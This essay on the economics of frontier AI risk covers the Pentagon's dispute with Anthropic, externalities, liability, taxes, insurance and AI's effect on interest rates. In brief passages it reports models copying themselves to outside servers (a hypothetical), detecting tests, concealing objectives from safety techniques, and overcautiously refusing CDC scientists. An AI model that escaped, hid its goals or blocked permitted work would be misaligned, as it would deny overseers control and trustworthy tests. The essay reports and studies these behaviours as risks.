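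In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the same demand applied to Anthropic's competitors.

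Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's abilities, but said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of Pentagon work. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

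Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Within hours OpenAI announced the Pentagon contract that swelled the QuitGPT boycott. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. Anthropic had no way to check that the Pentagon kept to Anthropic's two prohibitions either.

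### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, as the company explained in its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026), and it had to challenge the designations in separate courts. This is why some news reports correctly describe a victory for Anthropic and others correctly describe a defeat.

One designation relied on a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon could test each new version before using it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a new contract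 and told him they were "very close".

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also concluded that the government had not given Anthropic a hearing first. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it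 trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive or subversive, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". A supplier that openly enforces its contract terms is neither. Lin and the appeals court disagreed about the government's motives, but their rulings can both stand because the two laws define the risk differently.

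The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not ruled on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

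### Government purchasing as leverage

Anthropic would have lost at most $100 million a year if the Pentagon had simply cancelled its contract, but the ban on contractors threatened far more. Anthropic told the California court that it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and that its total revenue in 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

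Judge Lin called the ban a secondary boycott, meaning it pressured Anthropic through the companies it trades with. Consumers boycotting ChatGPT have to persuade each other to join, whereas Hegseth could tell thousands of contractors to choose between Anthropic and the military. Lin found that he had no legal authority to do so. By then, the government's lawyers had given up much of the ban and accepted that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

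The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop the last two prohibitions, but it did not need to, because OpenAI had already agreed to a contract and other suppliers followed in May. When several labs offer similar models, a large customer can get looser terms by changing supplier. A lab that refuses can then keep its own model out of a use it objects to, but the customer may still use another lab's model for the same purpose.

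Anthropic had earlier changed more of its terms through quiet negotiation than it did under the public threats. It had loosened its rules for national security customers and offered to remove most of the remaining restrictions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Safeguards that make sense for the general public can hinder scientists who study diseases, so a request for fewer restrictions is not always dangerous.

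Governments can also use their purchases to demand more caution. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified work, and had to meet strict security standards for cloud services. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before officials may use it in operations. A government could similarly make a contract depend on tests for dangerous behaviour. Because it can inspect a supplier before signing, it would learn much more than an ordinary customer does.

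None of this pressure slowed capability research, and the government's demand for strong models may have encouraged it. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic offered government agencies its new model, Mythos, for defending computer systems. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use it, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. The government has little reason to use its contracts to slow the development of the most capable models when it wants them for itself.

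The appeals court's ruling could make it more expensive for any lab to refuse the government's terms. A lab that turns down the Pentagon could lose its sales to defence contractors as well as the Pentagon's own business, a risk it doesn't face with ordinary customers. In her dissent, Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

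## Harms that no buyer pays for

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model pay for a safer chatbot because its mistakes cost them money. When a mistake costs somebody else money, neither the agency nor the lab has that reason to prevent it. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed the general problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the track. The railway pays for its coal and drivers, but it can ignore the burnt trees unless it has to compensate their owners.

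Suppose one more train a day brings in $1,000 in fares and costs the railway $800 to run, and its sparks destroy $300 worth of trees. The $300 is an externality, and adding it to the private cost of $800 gives a social cost of $1,100. The railway gains $200 by running the train, but society as a whole loses $100 if the fares match what the journeys are worth to the passengers. The passengers have no reason to complain, because their tickets would cost more if the price covered the trees.

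Data centres can similarly shift costs onto their neighbours. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that a utility in Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. When higher demand raises prices, sellers gain what buyers lose. The externality is clearer when a utility expands the grid for data centres that then use less power than expected, and recovers the cost from all its customers. Ohio's regulator now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it.

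### Who bears the harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Sorting them by who suffers is more helpful for judging what buyers can prevent.

Some harms fall on the user, who may get bad medical advice or lose data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on product safety and finds that the market partly limits such harms, since customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. The market limits them less when customers cannot see the danger.

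Other harms fall on identifiable third parties. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write convincing scam messages may be a satisfied customer, while his victims may never have used AI. These victims have no influence as customers, but they can sometimes sue or organise. Writers and artists have done both, with mixed results. In one case that Faivre and Cen describe, authors sued Anthropic for using their copyrighted books, and the court held that training a model on them was fair use.

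A few harms could reach everyone, for example if somebody used AI to design a virus that caused a pandemic. A customer would be in no more danger than anyone else, and switching labs would not protect her. Some harms may not involve a customer at all, as in Trout's example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Future people would lose the most from human extinction, but they cannot buy anything today, so they depend entirely on how much present buyers, investors and voters care about them.

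Labs do take some precautions against harms to outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Managers may act out of conscience, or because they fear regulation or scandal. But they have to weigh these motives against the profit from an earlier or less restricted release.

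### Damage beyond a firm's assets

A firm's interests can differ greatly from everyone else's. In a hypothetical case, releasing a model would earn a firm $10 billion but carry a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is 0.001 × $50 trillion, or $50 billion, five times what the firm would earn.

Now suppose the law makes the firm pay for all the damage it does. The firm has assets of $1 trillion and cannot pay more than that, so it expects to lose at most 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. On average the release leaves it $9 billion better off, so it goes ahead.

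If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the firm's expected loss is

*p* × min(damage, assets),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are the smaller amount, because a court can order it to pay the rest but nobody can collect the money.

This also distorts the firm's choice of safeguards. A safeguard that halved the probability of the disaster would be worth $25 billion to society, but the firm would pay no more than $500 million for it. A safeguard that limited the damage to $5 trillion would be worth $45 billion to society and nothing to the firm, because $5 trillion would still bankrupt it.

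Small firms can be judgment-proof even without a global disaster. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes this point about start-ups that sell legal advice from AI systems, using a theory from the legal economist Steven Shavell. Many of these start-ups have little money and also limit their liability in their terms of service. Trout says studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the effect in practice.

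Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. In 2025 he thought that start-ups such as Anthropic might go bankrupt, but Anthropic has since raised almost $118 billion by selling shares and could probably pay too. He concludes that companies' inability to pay damages is not the industry's main problem and that other distortions, including the race for market share, matter at least as much. His conclusion is convincing for damages of $20 billion, but no company could pay $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world produces in a year.

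A firm could be more careful than the formula implies for two reasons. First, a bankrupt firm would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions cost slightly less than they appear to. But with a 0.1 percent chance of bankruptcy, a dollar of precaution still costs the firm 99.9 cents. Second, the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits, which gives them a stronger reason to avoid bankruptcy. But if the $1 trillion is the firm's market value, it already includes those profits. Trying to avoid bankruptcy can also make a firm less careful, if it is more likely to fail because of low sales than because of a lawsuit.

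### Buyers who care

If customers try to supply the caution that the firm lacks, everyone will be tempted to free-ride by letting others pay, because safety from a global disaster is a public good. It protects people whether or not they have paid for it, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection of others.

Suppose the firm in the example has 100 million customers, who could stop the release by all moving to a safer but less convenient rival. Each customer who moves makes the release less likely by the same small amount and loses $100 in convenience. If they all move, they lose $10 billion in total and prevent $50 billion of expected harm. Each move therefore prevents $500 of expected harm, five times what it costs. But the customer who moves bears the whole $100, while the $500 benefit is spread over eight billion people, so her own share is less than a hundred-thousandth of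 a cent.

If she thinks only of herself, she stays. If she also gives others the weight λ from Broccardo and colleagues' model, she moves only when 500λ is more than 100, that is, when λ is above 0.2. Someone with a λ of 0.1 cares about others but still stays, and better information would not change her decision because she already knows all the numbers.

The same customer would vote for a law that stopped the release, just as the shareholders in that model vote for clean technology. The law would cost her the same $100, but the world would gain $30 billion after subtracting losses of $10 billion each for customers and the firm. She values that gain at $3 billion. Hardly anyone's concern for strangers grows in proportion to their number, but she would still vote for the law if her concern were many millions of times weaker. People who keep using a careless lab's product while asking the government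 to restrain it are therefore not necessarily hypocrites.

People could gain a great deal by paying for safety together. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. His main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of output every year.

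These inputs are partly guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. Even 1 percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

Jones's main estimates give no weight to future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. So even people who care only about those alive today would gain from paying together, but no customer has a selfish reason to pay alone.

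### Paying the firm to stop

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase replied to Pigou that the people involved can remove the inefficiency themselves if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. The extra train earns the railway a profit of $200 and burns $300 worth of trees. If the railway has the right to run it, the owners of the woods could pay the railway $250 not to, and both sides would gain. If the owners have the right to stop it, the railway would have to offer them at least $300 to let it run, which is more than the train's profit. The train doesn't run in either case, but the legal rights determine whether the owners have to pay to stop it.

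Coase's argument works best when few people are involved. In Tsoy's model, for example, making the lab liable for accidents gives similar results to leaving the cost with the travel agencies, because the two sides already bargain over a fee that can adjust to whoever bears the cost. Trout notes that three large car insurers can cooperate on road safety more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers can.

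In the AI example, the people at risk could in principle offer the firm $16 billion to cancel its release. Each of the world's eight billion people would pay $2 to avoid $6.25 of expected harm, and the firm would get more than the $10 billion it gave up. But collecting the money would probably cost more than $2 per person, and people would free-ride on these payments just as customers do. People also disagree about the size of the risk. Even if the deal went through, another firm could announce a dangerous release to get paid too.

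If everyone had a right to refuse the risk, any one of eight billion people could block a release that was good for almost everybody, or demand a fortune for agreeing to it. Future people could not take part in the bargaining whether or not this right existed. Coase knew that bargaining is often too expensive, and thought the choice was then between imperfect alternatives, including regulation and doing nothing.

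### How fast society should adopt AI

Stopping every risky release would also be a mistake, because some risks are worth taking. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast society should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. In the model, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch. If disaster strikes, the new technology does damage in every sector that uses it, and some sectors cannot switch back. The more capable the technology is, the more damage it does. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

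Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If no disaster has occurred, the chance falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40. A disaster would do yearly damage of between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, their formula implies that only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, rising to 29 percent after 30 years and 78 percent after 40.

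If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Faster improvement makes a later disaster worse, and it makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

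The slow timetable depends on several assumptions. In the model, disasters arrive at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so society learns as much by waiting as by using it. If people discover most dangers through use, waiting is less valuable. The 60-year figure also depends on a growth rate just below the 4 percent annual rate used to discount future output. The technology in the model keeps improving even if nobody adopts it, so the model is about when to deploy AI rather than how fast to develop it. In practice, sales help pay for labs' research, so slower adoption would probably slow research too.

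Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth is worth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six years' consumption, so running the AI for another year gains 10 percent and loses 6 percent (1 percent × 6). Running it remains worthwhile until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop at once.

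How long it takes to reach that point depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for becoming 55 times richer. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

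In a second model, all the risk comes at once when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and lifespans doubled | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives make a much bigger difference than infinite wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. But Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree. He also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. That option could make a risk unacceptable today even if it is below the cutoff.

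In both of Jones's models, a single planner decides for everyone and counts every death. A firm that counts only its own profits and losses has no reason to stop where the planner would, even if the planner accepts a high risk.

### Benefits that no seller collects

The $10 billion in the invented example is only what the firm earns. Customers may value the model at far more than they pay for it, and a drug company might use it to find a medicine that helps people who have no dealings with the lab. The firm's accounts leave out these benefits, just as they leave out the damage. If the firm collects a fifth of the total benefit, that total is $50 billion, which equals the expected harm. If it collects a tenth, the total is $100 billion, twice the expected harm, and the firm may be right to release the model even though it ignored most of the consequences.

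These positive spillovers can also make markets develop useful AI too slowly. Suppose a model for finding treatments for rare diseases would cost $2 billion to build, earn $1 billion and bring patients $20 billion worth of better health. No company would build it for profit. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms collect the full value of what they produce, so their finding that firms adopt too early may not apply to medicine. Jones's results for longer lives suggest that the health benefits could be very large.

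Safety research has positive spillovers too. Much of its cost comes up front, and rival labs can often use the results, so the lab that pays gets only part of the benefit. An industry can therefore release risky products too quickly while doing too little medical and safety research. Slowing down all AI would reduce the rush to release risky products but could also reduce this research further.

### Liability and taxes

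Governments can make firms pay for these harms either afterward, through liability, or beforehand, through a tax. The advantage of liability is that officials don't have to estimate the risk in advance. A lab that knows its model is dangerous also knows it may have to pay, even if the government suspects nothing. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability and other measures that apply after the harm work better than advance restrictions in many of the situations he models.

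Liability works best for moderate harms with identifiable victims. Victims have to prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when a model is one of many causes, and a lawsuit may cost more than a small loss. For very large harms, a firm again can't pay more than its assets, and the firm in the example went ahead even though it was fully liable. Lawsuits would also be no remedy for an extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

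A tax can avoid the limit on assets because the firm pays it in advance. If the government charged the firm the expected harm of $50 billion, a release that earned $10 billion would no longer be profitable. A safeguard that halved the risk would also halve the tax, so the firm would be willing to spend up to $25 billion on it instead of $500 million.

To set the right tax, however, the government has to know the risk. If it estimated the chance of disaster at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the tax would be $5 billion and the release would go ahead. Tests may not settle the question, since models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report. The right tax also depends heavily on how fast the technology is assumed to improve. In one sector of Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a disaster would do yearly damage of three times the sector's output,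 and firms would bear a little over half of that damage. By their formula, the tax should start at 45 percent of output if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and at over 300 percent if it improves by 3.8 percent.

Governments can more easily tax things they can measure, such as electricity or computer chips. Jones raises the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, to pay for safety research. Such a tax would apply to capability research and a lab's internal use of its own models, which customers hardly see. But careful and careless labs would pay the same amount per chip, so the tax wouldn't give either a reason to test its models more thoroughly. It would also make medical research with AI more expensive, unless the government exempted that research.

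Several American politicians have proposed taxing AI, though not always to correct an externality. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to pay a one-off tax in shares to start a public investment fund. This tax would share out the gains from AI, but the amount a company owed would not depend on how careful it was afterwards. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. That tax gives companies a reason to save power, but also to build in another state. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to wherever taxes are lowest, including abroad, and that some harms, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for taxation.

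When a company passes a tax on to its customers, the price of its product includes some of the cost of harm that was previously left out. This gives customers a reason to choose a less heavily taxed product even if they know nothing about AI safety, just as the shoppers in Hayek's example use less tin without knowing about the shortage. But the tax encourages them to choose the safer product only if it is higher on the riskier one, which a tax on chips or electricity does not ensure.

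## What insurance premiums and financial prices say about AI risk

An insurance premium, unlike a tax on chips, can be higher for a careless lab than for a careful one, because an insurer that pays for a lab's accidents has a reason to find out how careful the lab is. Financial prices could also show how likely investors think an AI boom or disaster is, since investors lose money when they misjudge the future.

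### From a risk to a premium

An insurer bases its premium on the loss it expects. Suppose a lab wants up to $100 million of cover against lawsuits, and the insurer estimates a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay the full amount. Its expected loss is $2 million a year, and after adding 30 percent for costs and profit it charges $2.6 million. If better monitoring of the lab's models would halve the chance of a claim, the premium could fall to $1.3 million. The lab would then save money as long as the monitoring cost less than $1.3 million a year.

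The insurer can also refuse to cover a lab that doesn't monitor its models, or make the lab pay the first part of every loss. It needs such conditions because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for accidents. Trout points out that insurance improves safety only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions more than make up for the care its customers stop taking.

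An insurer normally estimates the chance of a claim from past losses. A thousand shops with a 2 percent annual risk will make about 20 claims a year, so the insurer soon learns the rate. Five labs with the same risk would average one claim every ten years. After ten years, there would still be a 36 percent chance that none had made a claim, and the insurer would have little idea whether the true risk was 2 percent or 0.1 percent.

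Losses also need to be fairly independent. With a thousand separate shops, a year with more than 35 claims would be very rare. If a thousand businesses rely on one AI model, a single flaw could harm them all. The insurer might pay nothing for decades and then face a thousand claims at once. The average cost could be the same, but the insurer would have to keep far more money in reserve.

Finally, an insurer has to limit what it will pay. Trout's ceiling of $20 billion for one company is generous, since all American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. In the earlier example, a release had a 0.1 percent chance of doing $50 trillion of damage, so the expected harm to society was $50 billion. An insurer that would pay at most $20 billion expects to lose only $20 million on this release, so even a perfectly calculated premium would reflect just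 1/2,500 of the expected harm.

### Trout's case for compulsory cover

Trout nevertheless thinks that insurance could make frontier labs safer, mainly by preventing disasters that harm outsiders. He sees much less need for insurance against everyday product faults, where customers and courts already give labs good reasons to be careful.

He thinks these reasons are too weak in the case of disasters. Labs are racing for market share, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Managers usually stay for only a few years, so they may never face the consequences of neglecting a rare danger. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, but the lab that caused it would suffer only part of that damage. If an insurer raises a lab's premium to reflect the risk of a future disaster, the lab has to pay more this year, which managers are more likely to notice.

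Labs probably won't buy enough of this insurance voluntarily, so Trout wants governments to require it. The requirement would cover only catastrophic risks, with high coverage limits, and apply to a few major developers. A lab could not satisfy it with a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself. Ideally, all the labs would use one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

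Several insurers competing for a handful of huge customers might charge too little or ask for few safeguards, which is a reason to have only one, even in a proposal that relies on markets. Sceptics of Trout's general approach have documented insurers that underpriced risks to gain customers, and others whose safety requirements were only a formality. A single insurer would have less reason to do either, and would keep more of the benefit if it paid for safety research. A mutual would still have to be strict with its own owners, which could be difficult if they all want to release models quickly.

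The proposal also depends on liability law, because a liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable. In earlier work, Trout argued that developers should be liable, up to a fixed limit, for a narrow set of catastrophes even if nobody can prove they were negligent.

No private insurer can cover human extinction, as Trout acknowledges. He expects that precautions against smaller disasters would often reduce this risk too, which is plausible if the same failure could lead to either. He also suggests that the government could charge labs a premium for the disasters that private insurers can't cover. As he says, this would be a tax on the risk, so officials would again have to estimate its size.

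Inspections could partly make up for the lack of past claims, but inspectors need reliable tests. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well their behaviour matches what it intended "may decline as a result". If a lab can't reliably test its own models, an insurer will struggle to tell which labs are careful.

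### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 most insurance for AI accidents came from policies that did not mention AI. For instance, a technology company's professional liability policy might pay if its AI agent introduced a bug into a customer's code, and a general liability policy might pay if an AI system in a machine injured somebody. Trout reports that insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the losses seen so far.

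In the 2010s, some insurers discovered that their ordinary property policies also covered cyberattacks, a risk they had never priced in. To avoid repeating that mistake with AI, some began to exclude it from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

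Other insurers saw a new market. In 2025 several firms at Lloyd's of London began insuring businesses against losses from badly performing chatbots, through a start-up called Armilla. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies could reward a business for choosing a more reliable model, but they cover everyday errors, where Trout thinks insurance is least necessary.

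AI disasters remained largely uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit the payment for any single claim. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI accident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover.

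An AI exclusion in an insurance policy is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because an insurer may exclude a risk that it expects to be expensive or doesn't know how to price. Either way, a lab can't get a lower premium for that risk by being careful.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in having few operators, few past accidents and a small chance of enormous damage. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, too little to persuade electricity companies to build reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore limited the companies' liability and committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance.

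Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with money from the industry. Today a plant's owner buys $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more than this, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. The owners also have a mutual that insures damage to the plants themselves and charges less when a plant does well in the industry's own safety reviews. This is close to what Trout wants for AI, and it shows that insurers can set premiums without a long record of claims. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within their limit.

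It is hard to know how much safer insurance has made nuclear power, because a government agency also licenses every reactor and can shut it down. The American system's payout limit is also low. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen (nearly $190 billion), about twelve times what the American system could pay. Reactors are also easier to insure than frontier AI models in one respect, because the same reactor design may run for decades, while labs replace their models every few months.

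### Why AI should affect interest rates

Insurers can decline to price a disaster, but people trade government bonds every day, whatever they think of AI. Those trades determine the real interest rate, what a lender earns after inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that this rate should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them.

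Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save either. If enough people expect either outcome, borrowers have to compete for fewer savings, and interest rates rise.

Economists summarise the argument in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + θ*g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as γ does in Jones's models. ρ (rho) measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and a higher risk of extinction makes it larger.

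With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. If growth stayed at 1 percent but people saw an additional 5 percent risk of extinction each year, ρ would rise to about 6 percent and the interest rate would rise to about 7 percent.

Nothing like this has happened. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* puts the long-run US real rate at about 2 percent in May 2026. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, Chow and his co-authors offered two explanations for low rates. Investors might be right that such powerful AI is decades away, or they might be badly underestimating how soon it will arrive.

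The formula also allows a third possibility, that investors expect a serious but moderate risk. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in 30 years. At a real rate of 2 percent, it costs about $55.20 today. If everyone comes to believe that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction before then, they will pay 10 percent less, or about $49.70. The real rate at that price is only 2.4 percent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. If every investor accepted the higher figure and expected the disaster within 30 years, the 30-year interest rate would still be only 3 percent. With θ at 1, a 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in 20 years' time would give a rate of about 2.3 percent, almost the same as a 10 percent chance of extinction would. A normal interest rate therefore does not show that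 investors think AI is safe, and a slightly higher one would not show whether they expected faster growth or extinction.

Growth doesn't always raise interest rates, even in theory. If people become less certain about their future income, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. With θ at 1, if the typical variation in yearly growth rises from 2 to 20 points, the rate falls by about 2 percentage points. Chow and colleagues also mention that AI might hold rates down by creating new products so attractive that people keep wanting more money however rich they are.

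The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about AI's effect on interest rates using different models. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that are richer when AI arrives control more AI labour, and the expectation of this raises interest rates beforehand. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of his later paper, which allows for more differences between investors. In that paper's model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

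Using forecasts for 89 countries and prices of inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which favours the simpler theory. But none of the forecasts was close to 30 percent growth, so this pattern may be a poor guide to how AI would affect rates.

### Bonds and new AI models

Many things affect interest rates, so economists have also looked at how rates change when investors learn something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the yields on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it and holds it until it pays out, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

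Yields fell on average around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The simple theory predicts the opposite if a new model makes people expect either faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

To test whether this was chance, the economists repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates in place of the release dates. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that changes this large would occur only 4 percent of the time within three weeks on either side of a date, but 13 percent of the time within six weeks, which is too often to rule out chance.

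They also divided the releases into two groups using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around releases in the first group.

In a simple model that ignores differences between people, each release would have lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless wealth, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to a drop of 1.5 points in growth or 2.9 points in the chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and doubt the model's assumptions.

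Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which a change in the risk of extinction alone cannot explain. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay out on the same date are equally worthless to an investor who has died, so a change in this risk would move both prices by the same proportion. Investors may have lowered their forecasts of inflation.

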